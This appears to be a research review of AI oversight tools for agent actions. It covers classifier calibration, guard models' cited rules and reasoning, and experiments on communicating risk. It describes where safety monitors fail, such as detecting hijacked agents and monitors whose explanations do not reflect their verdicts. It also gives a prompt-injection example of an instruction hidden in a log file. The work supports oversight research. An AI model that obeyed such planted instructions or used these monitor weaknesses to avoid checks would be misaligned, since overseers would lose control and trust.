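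Na's results suggest that a classifier can be well calibrated without written reasoning. Na's ResponseGuard reads a request, an AI response and any image in a single pass and returns a probability of harm. Its calibration error was 4.3%, which a simple rescaling cut to 1.5%. Na compared it with a reasoning guard that put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the reasoning guard caught only about a tenth as many harmful responses as usual. The two guards are built on different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Chegini and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of reasoning because they switched it on and off in the same model.

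A tool that gives both reasons and a usable probability should therefore probably produce them separately. It could take the score from a single pass and then ask a model to write the reasons. Na suggests writing explanations only when someone audits a decision, which would also save time, since the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict and ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds. Another option is to average the scores with and without reasoning, which Chegini and colleagues tried for detecting false statements in AI answers. On one dataset, at a 1% false alarm rate, the average caught 79% of them, compared with 71% for the scores with reasoning and 27% for those without.

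Reasons produced separately from a score may have little to do with it. A tool that reports only a verdict has less need to keep its reasoning separate, since reasoning usually makes the verdict more accurate.

### Repairing a score

Developers can often improve a classifier's calibration without retraining it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds value by the same number, called the temperature. Suppose a classifier gives an action a 99% chance of harm. The odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.6. A temperature of 2 halves this to 2.3, which is a score of 91%. The same temperature raises a 4% score to 17%. To choose the temperature, the developer collects labeled examples that the classifier wasn't trained on, tries different values and keeps the one with the lowest log loss.

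Temperature scaling suits a classifier that is too confident in both directions. It never changes the order of the scores. It also leaves a score of 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a classifier whose scores are all too high.

Platt scaling can correct scores that are too high on average, because it multiplies the log-odds by one number and then adds another. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that screens people for diabetes risk. Its raw scores put the average risk of developing diabetes within a year at 21.3%, but only about 6% of people developed it. The fitted correction multiplies the log-odds by 1.0049, which changes almost nothing, and subtracts 1.5693, which divides the odds by 4.8. A raw score of 20% becomes about 5%, and the average score falls to 6.0%.

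When the base rate changes, the log-odds need the same kind of shift. In the earlier example, where harmful actions made up half of the test set but only 1 in 1,000 real actions, the correction is to subtract 6.9 from every log-odds value. LLaDA-Guard would need a similar correction in normal use because the formula that turns its comparison into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

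In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested classifiers that look for agents acting on an attacker's instructions. They calculated that if 2% of sessions contained an attack, about 8% of one classifier's flags would be right. Even with the base rate still at 2%, that figure could be anywhere from 4% to 12%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

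Calibration fixes also transfer poorly between datasets. Liu and colleagues chose a temperature for each guard model on one dataset and applied it to the rest. WildGuard's average calibration error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A company that wants calibrated scores for its own agents will probably need labeled examples of what those agents do.

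### Scores for agents' actions

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) report the lowest published calibration error for agents' plans in *NEXUS*. Their tool checks a plan against nine rules and calculates a score from nine simple features, such as the number of steps and whether any step is irreversible. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, to 1.3%. The Brier score after scaling was 0.041.

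The score has a limited but useful role in NEXUS. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the tool blocks the plan when the score is at least 75% and otherwise asks the user. In a test on 128 plans, using the score this way changed the verdict on 35 plans from "ask" to "block", and the researchers had labeled all 35 as plans to block.

The 1.3% error is not a reliable guide to the tool's error in practice. The researchers generated all the plans from nine templates, so the test plans closely resembled the training plans. They fitted the Platt scaling on only 60 cases, and they haven't yet tested the tool on records of real agents. The stated sizes of the three parts of the dataset add up to 491, not the stated total of 428.

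Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, tested scores on a larger set of 3,000 proposed uses of an agent's "skills", add-ons that let it do things like run code or send email. One score used the user's request and what the agent had done so far. Another combined this with a fixed rating of how dangerous the skill is in general. On the main test set, the combined score was slightly better than the first at finding the riskiest cases, but its calibration error was higher (27.7% against 21.6%). The fixed rating alone had the lowest error, 14.9%, so choosing by calibration alone would have meant choosing a score that ignores what the agent is trying to do and ranks cases barely better than chance.

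None of these figures measures whether a score predicts harm. Zhang and colleagues had no record of what happened after each action, so they derived its "true" risk from labels. They assigned 0 if the right response was to allow the action, 0.5 if it was to ask a person and 1 if it was to block it, then adjusted these values with a formula based on the type of attack and other details. A target of 0.5 means that a person should review the action, which may be sensible even when the chance of harm is only 4%. An overseer who read a perfectly accurate score as a probability would therefore greatly overestimate many risks.

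Abbasi and colleagues come closest to testing a current leading model as a monitor of agents' actions. They ran AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge whether each step serves a goal the user didn't set, with its published instructions on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The monitor ranked sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.930. But with Llama and the published decision rule, only 9.6% of its flags would be correct if 2% of sessions contained an attack, or about nine false alarms for each correct one.

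One likely reason is that the rule flags a session if it flags any step. If each harmless step had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and these were independent, a harmless session of 30 steps would have a 26% chance of being flagged. For the same reason, the highest of 30 calibrated step scores isn't a calibrated score for the session. Abbasi and colleagues used this maximum to rank sessions with Llama. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, they counted the flagged steps, which doesn't give a probability either.

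The study also found that classifiers trained on one collection of agent sessions ranked sessions from another no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it rescales the scores without changing their order.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the calibration of a current leading model's scores for real agent actions. The results for text give some idea of what to expect, but calibration is harder to check for agents' actions than for text.

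### Checking scores for rare harms

The most serious harms are rare, so checking a low score takes a very large number of cases. Suppose an oversight tool gives 3,000 actions a score close to zero and none of them causes harm. The true rate of harm could still be about 0.1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 3,000 actions would be harmless. In general, after *n* cases without harm, the upper limit of the usual 95% confidence range is about 3/*n*. To show that the risk is below the 0.8% threshold in the backup example, a company would need about 375 similar deletions, none of them harmful. For a harm grave enough to justify a threshold of 0.001%, it would need 300,000.

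A perfect result on a small test can mislead for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues report that NEXUS allowed all 25 harmless sessions in one test. Their confidence interval for the true share of harmless sessions allowed runs from 86% to 100%, so the tool might still interrupt one in eight.

Scores in the middle are easier to check, but checking them still takes a fair amount of data. If a tool gives each of 100 deletions a score of 4% and the score is exactly right, anything from one to eight harmful deletions would be unsurprising. A company couldn't tell from this sample whether the real risk was 2% or 7%.

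High scores may be rare as well. In OpenAI's figures for Codex, the automatic reviewer denied seven actions in 10,000. At that rate, collecting 100 denials to examine would take about 143,000 actions. The denied actions never ran, so nobody would know for certain what they would have done.

### When reviewers disagree about what is harmful

Because they lack data on outcomes, developers usually ask people to label actions as safe or risky. A classifier's score can then be calibrated only against those labels, and reasonable people may label the same action differently.

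In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three simulated reviewers label 125 actions of coding agents, such as installing a software package, editing a configuration file and deploying code to a test server. Many of the actions were chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewers were language models, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

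A score can't be calibrated to both of these reviewers, however it is rescaled. The cautious reviewer considered 64% of the actions risky, and the pragmatic reviewer considered 30% risky. A score calibrated to the cautious reviewer's labels would average 64%, so its calibration error against the pragmatic reviewer's labels would be at least 34 points, more than twice the best averages that Liu and colleagues found.

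It is hard to know how much real overseers would disagree. Turan told the simulated reviewers to have different attitudes, which guaranteed some disagreement, and a test set with more routine actions would probably have produced less. But the labels Turan used as correct answers were one person's judgments, and the majority of the simulated reviewers matched them only 74% of the time. Many test sets may contain similar disagreements that nobody has measured.

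Some of this disagreement is about tolerance for risk. Like the two overseers in the backup example, reviewers can agree on the chance of harm and still disagree about whether to call an action "risky". A score that predicts this label therefore mixes the chance of harm with the reviewers' tolerance for it. If the score predicts a specific event instead, overseers can set a threshold that reflects their own tolerance.

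A risk score can be checked against outcomes when it predicts a definite event, such as a robot collision. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a robot's next movement will cause one. In one test of 1,000 examples, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 7.2% to 5.2% and the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079. The predictions could still be improved, but an overseer would know that the percentage is the estimated chance of a collision.

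A company could do something similar for some of its agents' actions, such as deletions. It could define harm as someone asking to restore the file within a year, then count how often that happens at each score. The count would cover only deletions that the tool or an overseer had allowed, which are probably safer than those they stopped. To learn about the stopped deletions, the company could let the agent move those files to a hidden archive instead and record which ones people miss. That wouldn't work for an email to a customer or a password posted in public, since the company can't take either back.

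## Tests of whether stated rules and explanations are correct

Checking whether a 4% risk score is accurate takes hundreds of similar actions, but an overseer can often check a cited rule in the case at hand. Developers can also measure in advance how often a tool cites the right rule, though few do. According to *ConsisGuard* (2026), most research on guard models that write out their reasoning still judges them mainly by the accuracy of their final verdicts.

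### Three questions about a reason

Suppose a tool blocks the backup deletion and cites "Policy 3: never delete the only copy; no other copy found". There are three separate questions to ask about this reason:

- Does the rule apply? It doesn't if the company exempts backups older than a year.
- Are the facts true? They aren't if there is a copy on tape.
- Did the reason produce the verdict? It didn't if the classifier reacted to the word "customers" in the file's name and a model then wrote a plausible justification.

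The third question matters mainly to auditors, because the employee can act on a correct reason even if that reason didn't produce the verdict, as Fok and Weld's argument implies.

Whether a rule applies can depend on small details of wording. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model that lists the identifiers of the rules an agent broke, gives the example of an agent whose operation fails, which breaks a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, a call that crosses a boundary counts as a violation even if it returns an error, but considering such a call doesn't. The model that judges the agents must cite the number of the call, the clause it violates and a short rationale based on the evidence, so a person who doubts the judgment can check the relevant line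 of the log.

### How tools produce their reasons

The simplest method is to match actions against fixed rules with ordinary code, as AgentTrust does with its 170 rules. If a match triggers a block, we know that the rule produced the verdict. But code applies rules literally, so a rule that looks for delete commands would miss an agent that overwrote a backup with an empty file.

Traditional safety classifiers learn from thousands of labeled examples and never receive the policy that the labelers followed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy along with the text to classify, reason about how the policy applies, and return a conclusion with that reasoning. A developer can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. The models classify messages and chats, so a company using them on agents would have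 to describe each proposed action in text.

A model's written reasoning may describe the policy incorrectly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that the company did not directly train the models to reason in any particular way. It warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. An overseer who read only the reasoning might enforce a clause that doesn't exist. A tool could reduce this risk by copying the clause from the policy file instead of letting the model restate it.

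*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines a language model with rules that code can check. The model extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into logic, and human experts can correct the result. For example, "Never delete the only copy" might become "if the agent deletes a file, another copy exists". When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action and determines which of their conditions are true, for instance by searching the agent's history. It then runs code to check each rule and returns a verdict, a list of broken rules and an explanation.

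ShieldAgent can allow an action that breaks a rule, because some of the extracted rules may be inaccurate or unimportant. It learns a weight for each rule from examples of safe and unsafe actions, and compares two possible worlds, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't. Each world's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of the weights of the rules satisfied in that world.

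Suppose only Policy 3 applies, its weight is 2, and the file has no other copy. Keeping the file follows the rule and scores e² ≈ 7.4, while deleting it breaks the rule and scores e⁰ = 1. The probabilities are therefore 88% for keeping and 12% for deleting, a gap of 76 percentage points. ShieldAgent blocks an action if its probability is lower than the alternative's by more than a set margin. If the rule's weight were only 0.1, the gap would be just 5 points, and a margin of 10 points would allow the deletion even though the tool had detected the violation. These probabilities measure how well an action fits the weighted rules, so an overseer shouldn't read them as chances of harm.

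### How often tools cite the right rule

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on records of web agents, including agents they had attacked to make them break particular rules. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the whole policy and asked it for a verdict and a list of broken rules.

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also measured verdicts and rules separately. Its small guard model chooses a branch in a tree of policies, then classifies the action under the policy on that branch. The model chose the right branch in 93.1% of cases, but the choice was made easier because the request already stated the kind of audit to carry out and, for legal questions, which law or company policy applied. In tests of compliance with laws and platform policies, the model also had to pick the specific category of violation, such as the clause.

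| Tool and test | Correct verdicts | Correct rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy, web agents | 73–76% | Named 31.5% of broken rules |
| ShieldAgent, web agents | 90–92% | Named 88–93% of broken rules |
| Jev-Guard, laws and platform policies | 95.3% | F1 of 58.2% for the category |

The measures differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but both GPT-4o and Jev-Guard did much worse on rules than on verdicts. Asking GPT-4o about one rule at a time helped it name 69% to 75% of the broken rules, but also led to false alarms on 15% to 18% of safe records. ShieldAgent named a high share of the rules with a false alarm rate of about 5%, but the measure doesn't penalize a tool for citing extra rules that weren't broken. The attacks also targeted rules that had already been extracted from policy documents, so the test shows little about what might be lost in translating the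 policies into logic.

Verdicts can improve while the choice of rule gets worse. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to pick policies from a library before judging what an agent had done. When they enlarged the library from 10 to 50 policies, the model retrieved the right policy less often (97.1% of the time instead of 99.4%), but its average F1 for detecting unsafe behavior rose from 86.1% to 87.9%. Further training had earlier raised the share of correct retrievals from 94.4% to 98.5%, but the average number of policies retrieved also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. A retrieval counted as correct if the right policy was anywhere among those retrieved, so some of the gain may come from retrieving more policies. An overseer who received three policies would still have to work out which one mattered.

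Newer general models have trouble with complicated policies too. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) had models read a chat and a policy, then list every rule the chat broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed everything in made-up concepts, so models couldn't rely on what they already knew about safety.

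| Share of lists exactly right | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The last row suggests that the guard model could apply many of the rules individually but not a whole policy at once. A tool that checked each clause separately might cite rules more accurately, though it would cost more to run.

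These scores are probably lower than the accuracy an overseer would experience, because one mistake anywhere in the list counts as a failure, while an overseer needs only one correctly cited rule to stop a deletion. A model that judged each of 16 independent rules correctly 96% of the time would get the whole list right only 52% of the time. OpenAI used a similarly strict measure when it gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b several policies at once. The model classified 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them.

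The kinds of mistakes the models made are more worrying than their scores. They often matched keywords without checking who had said what. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. The models also applied exceptions because of a single phrase, even when the rest of the chat ruled the exception out. An oversight tool with the same weakness might exempt a backup from Policy 3 because it was in a folder called "old".

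SafePyramid covers chats rather than agents' actions, and its answer key isn't perfect. Language models wrote the chats and policies and decided by majority vote which rules each chat broke. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the answers they sampled.

### Whether the reason produced the verdict

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) points out that developers rarely test whether a guard model's explanation reflects what drove its verdict. One way to test this is to remove the reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of the same small Llama model on 127,465 labeled conversations, one to write its reasoning before the verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Their average F1 scores were 81.35% and 81.42%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A published reasoning guard with a more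 elaborate training recipe reached 82.05% on the same base model, so any benefit from reasoning was small.

Na also had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs, much as in the ResponseGuard study. This doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the verdict, because sound reasoning should also lead to the same answer every time. Na found stronger evidence with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe detected signs of the final verdict near the beginning of the reasoning, with about as much confidence as at the end. For this guard, the written reasoning probably justified a verdict that the model had already reached.

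The result may not extend to complicated policies. Na studied small models and short texts, and expects reasoning to help when a decision takes several steps or requires looking something up. SafePyramid supports that expectation. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort made little difference for independent rules, but improved its average matching score by 5.5 points for policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points for those with made-up concepts. Reasoning may help slightly even in ordinary text screening. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that training a model to reason in its internal activations raised F1 by about one point compared with training on verdicts alone, but this reasoning isn't text that an overseer could read.

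Another test is to change one fact in a case and compare the effect on the decision with what the model writes about it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports such a test of several leading models, whose options included halting a deployment. When the researchers raised the probability in a scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. This may be reasonable, since the higher probability can still be on the same side of the threshold, but an overseer can't tell from a rationale which of the facts it mentions affected the decision. Some rationales also left out factors that did change decisions, which is harder to excuse.

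Overall, the evidence gives an overseer little reason to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its verdict.

### Combining rules with probabilities

A tool often has to apply a firm rule to uncertain facts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against sending proprietary information to an outside service. An agent is about to send a request based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message is sensitive and a 25% chance that the second is.

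If the tool applies a limit of 50% to each message separately, it treats both as harmless and allows the request. But the request breaks the rule if either message is sensitive. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is sensitive is 0.55 × 0.75, or about 41%. The chance of a breach is therefore about 59%, which is over the limit.

The messages may well be correlated, since both could concern the same project. If the second is sensitive only when the first is, the chance of a breach is 45%. If they are never both sensitive, it is 45% + 25% = 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound that holds whatever the correlation, which is 70% here. The exact calculation becomes too slow for long sequences of actions, so they developed a faster one that may overstate the bound but never understates it. The tool blocks the action if the bound exceeds the limit.

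This caution can cause many false alarms. If a request drew on 50 messages, each with an independent 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance of a breach would be 64%, but the upper bound would be 100%. Engineers can tighten the bound by giving the tool information about correlations. In the two-message example, knowing that sensitive messages tend to occur together would lower it from 70% to 59%. The method also needs a calibrated classifier, because the bound depends on the accuracy of the starting probabilities.

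A report to the overseer could combine a cited rule with a probability: "Policy 7: no proprietary data to outside services; up to 70% chance that these two messages contain some". The overseer would know which rule might be broken, which messages to read and how uncertain the tool was. Because the percentage would cover only the chance of a breach, the overseer would still have to consider how much harm a breach would do.

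### Harms that no rule foresaw

A tool that only cites rules has nothing to report when an action is harmful but breaks none of them. Suppose the agent instead moves the backup to a temporary folder that the server empties every night. Policy 3 forbids deletion, so a literal reading would allow the move.

Actions that are each allowed can also add up to harm. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a log file, causing an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, but the repeated restarts keep the service offline.

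The security tool RATION uses two kinds of limits. Some come from the user's request, such as whom the agent may email or how much it may spend. If an action would break one of these, RATION blocks it and tells the agent which rule it would break. Other limits come from records of similar tasks and cover the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. Each of these is set at the level that 95% of past harmless tasks stayed within. If a task exceeds one, RATION holds the action and asks the agent to reconsider. On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%.

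A message based on the second kind of limit, such as "more changes than 95% of similar tasks", is easy to verify but weak evidence of harm. If new tasks resemble the old ones, about 5% of harmless tasks will exceed each limit, and up to 15% will exceed at least one of the three. The limits also wouldn't catch a single damaging action, such as moving the backup.

A company could write a broader rule, such as "avoid irreversible loss of data". This would cover the temporary folder, but the overseer would have to work out how the loss might happen, which makes the citation harder to check. A score can flag an action without any rule, but a classifier may also fail on harms unlike those in its training data, as Abbasi and colleagues' poor results on unfamiliar agent sessions suggest. For unforeseen harms, an evidence display that included the new location and the nightly cleanup might help most,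 provided the tool checked for them.

### Contesting, auditing and repairing

Reasons are also useful after the decision. An employee who thinks a score of 4% is too high has little basis for an objection, but one who receives a cited rule can object that the tape exists, that the exemption for old backups applies, or that the rule makes no sense. The company could then fix the problem by extending the search to tapes, rewording the exemption or dropping the rule.

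Such repairs work only if changing the rule changes the verdict, which isn't always true. Jev-Guard keeps its diagnosis of an action separate from the decision to allow it, so that an investigator can save a phishing email even though the tool correctly labels it as harmful. But editing the policy behind the diagnosis doesn't change what the tool blocks, so an employee could get a rule corrected and still have the action blocked.

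Hu and colleagues also tested how well the diagnosis follows an edited rule. They wrote 30 cases in which the edit should change the answer and 30 in which it shouldn't. The part of the model that labels actions "compliant" or "violation" was correct both before and after the edit in 21 of the first 30 cases and all 30 of the others. The part that labels them "safe" or "unsafe" got all 30 changes right but kept labeling six permitted actions as unsafe. A company that edits its policy should therefore test the tool on both kinds of case before relying on it.

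Auditors often need to know the agent's reasons for acting as well as the tool's verdict. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, built a test with questions such as which policy led an agent to cancel a reservation, or where it got the reservation number. Each question has one correct source in the session record. Their best system found it 64.5% of the time, so an auditor who accepted its answers without checking would be wrong about a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model they tested, found it 60.4% of the time. Even a correct answer identifies only the basis for the action in the visible record, not what caused it inside the model.

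### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. An agent that frees up disk space usually wouldn't count as high-risk. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't prescribe a score, a verdict or a cited rule.

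Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check which date now applies to their kind of system.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) compare Article 14 with their own account of effective oversight. They argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The format of a tool's report mostly affects the overseer's knowledge, which in their account includes what the risk is and what would reduce it. An overseer who reads "High risk: ask" learns only that there may be a problem,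 while one who reads "no other copy found" can also see a possible remedy, such as making a copy before deleting the file. But even an accurate reason won't help if the stop button doesn't work, or if the job is so monotonous that the overseer has stopped paying attention.

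## Experiments on communicating risk in numbers, words and categories

An accurate report is useful only if the overseer understands it and acts on it sensibly. For decades, psychologists have described the same risk to people in different formats and compared their responses. These experiments didn't involve AI agents, so they can only suggest how overseers would react.

It also matters whether an experiment measured which format people prefer, what they understand or what they decide. People may like a format they misunderstand, or understand a number without knowing what to do about it.

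### How people read probability words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* as a warning about vague language. An overseer could misread "low risk" in the same way.

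The best-known experiments on words for probability concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its reports use "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read 13 sentences containing such words and estimate the probability the IPCC had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word.

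| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate without a range in the sentence | Median estimate with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Some of the confusion may come from how the sentences were worded. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who lost track of the double negative would give a high number.

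A later survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, found the same drift toward the middle. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that in every sample, people took the IPCC's words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numbers brought their estimates closer to the official meanings and made interpretations of the terms more similar across languages.

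Misreading low probabilities would be a particular problem for overseers, because most agent actions are unlikely to do harm. If a tool called a 0.5% risk "very unlikely" and the overseer read that as 17% or 33%, they would stop the backup deletion whether their threshold was 0.8% or 10%.

According to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), intelligence agencies adopted policies for communicating probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, and nearly all of them chose standardized words. The US standard has seven levels with ranges that don't overlap. For example, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%.

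Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how best to show readers these definitions. They gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writer could have meant, and measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range.

| Where readers could find the definition | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% |
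| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% |

Fewer than half of the participants opened the table or reported using the pop-up. Many users of an oversight tool would probably also miss an explanation of "high risk" that appears only behind an information icon, so the message itself needs to include the number. A numerical range seems to work about as well without a word beside it, so the word may add little to comprehension.

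Context changes what the words mean to people. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe an experiment in which people chose words for the chance of catching malaria on a trip. Those who believed the trip was to Honolulu chose terms such as "quite unlikely", while those who believed it was to Calcutta chose stronger terms and later remembered a higher number. In another experiment, people interpreted a doctor's "slight chance" differently for a minor condition, such as warts, than for a serious one, such as skin cancer. "Low risk" could therefore suggest different probabilities for a folder of thumbnails and a customer database.

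Words can also imply advice that the writer didn't intend. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read that a treatment had "some possibility" of being effective or that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group assigned the same probability to both phrases, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading "some possibility".

Rounding a number to a word loses information, even if everyone interprets the word correctly. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts of world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They replaced the forecasters' percentages with coarser categories, including the seven levels of the US standard, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

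A small loss of accuracy can still change decisions. If a tool reported 12% for every deletion in the earlier example, where half scored 4% and half scored 20%, its Brier score would rise by only 0.0064, but the overseer with a 10% threshold would lose an extra 150 minutes per 100 deletions. This assumes that the original scores are calibrated. The forecasters' percentages contained real detail, but many safety classifiers' scores are so far off that rounding them might lose very little.

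### Who prefers numbers, and what numbers change

According to Budescu, people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words because words feel more natural and a number can suggest false precision. People who receive the information often feel differently. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that most nonexperts preferred numbers, while intelligence analysts were about evenly split. Most people in both groups considered numbers more informative.

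Both groups also confused the probability of an event with the analyst's confidence in the assessment. An overseer could easily make the same mistake with AgentTrust's confidence value.

Preferences can change with experience. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that spent eight years adding numbers such as "1/10" to its probability words. Members resisted at first, partly because they feared readers would think the numbers came from a scientific calculation. They later got used to the practice, and its promoter reported that they paid more attention to the judgments behind the numbers.

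There is some evidence that numbers also change decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Overseers who received numbers would probably stop more actions and make more checks. That would help if they currently approve too much, but it could waste a lot of time if they don't.

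However, the same researchers found that when professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, giving a number made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at the task. This is a reason for caution about asking overseers to state their own probability before they see the tool's score, as some methods of aligning the score with human judgment would require.

### Weather forecasts with advice or probabilities

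Weather experiments are closer to the choice between a score and a verdict, because they compare a probability with a recommendation and record what people do. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, give two reasons to expect a probability to help. It lets people with different tolerances for risk make different choices, and it may preserve trust, because a forecast seems less wrong if it gave the actual outcome some chance.

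In the experiments, participants managed a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost money, but if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. Everyone received a forecast of the overnight low. Some also received advice on whether to salt, some the probability of freezing, and some both.

People who were given the probability salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't. They also trusted the forecast more. Less accurate forecasts made people who had only the temperature reluctant to salt, but adding the probability reduced this effect. Advice alone didn't improve decisions, and advice combined with a probability worked best.

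In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied how often advice to salt roads turned out to be unnecessary. People made worse decisions both when false alarms were very common and when they were very rare. The second result makes sense if avoiding false alarms means not advising salt on some nights that do freeze. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change people's decisions or how often they followed the advice, but adding a probability to the advice improved both.

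These results seem to conflict with Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, in which loan specialists did better with a verdict than with the score behind it. One difference is that the loan specialists saw either the AI's score or its verdict, while everyone in the weather experiments had a temperature forecast. A forecast of 1°C already gives some idea of the chance of freezing, so advice to salt may have added little. The weather experiments also suggest that a tool could report both a verdict and a probability, such as "Ask: 4% chance of harm", though an overseer with an unusual threshold would still need to know when to ignore the verdict.

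Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, concludes from this line of research that the benefits of numerical probabilities don't depend on higher education or special abilities. That is encouraging for companies whose employees oversee agents without training in statistics. But the salting task was unusually favorable to scores because participants knew the cost of each mistake, faced the same choice many times and found out the temperature after each decision. Overseers often know neither how bad a mistake would be nor how their decisions turned out.

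### Natural frequencies

A tool could also express a risk as a count, such as "3 of 1,000 such actions caused harm". The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people reason better with such counts, called natural frequencies, if the counts preserve how common the event is.

The earlier estimate that only about 8% of a tool's flags were right used natural frequencies: 90 correct flags out of 1,089. With the base rate and the tool's two flagging rates given as probabilities, the same calculation is:

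**(0.1% × 90%) / (0.1% × 90% + 99.9% × 1%) ≈ 8%**

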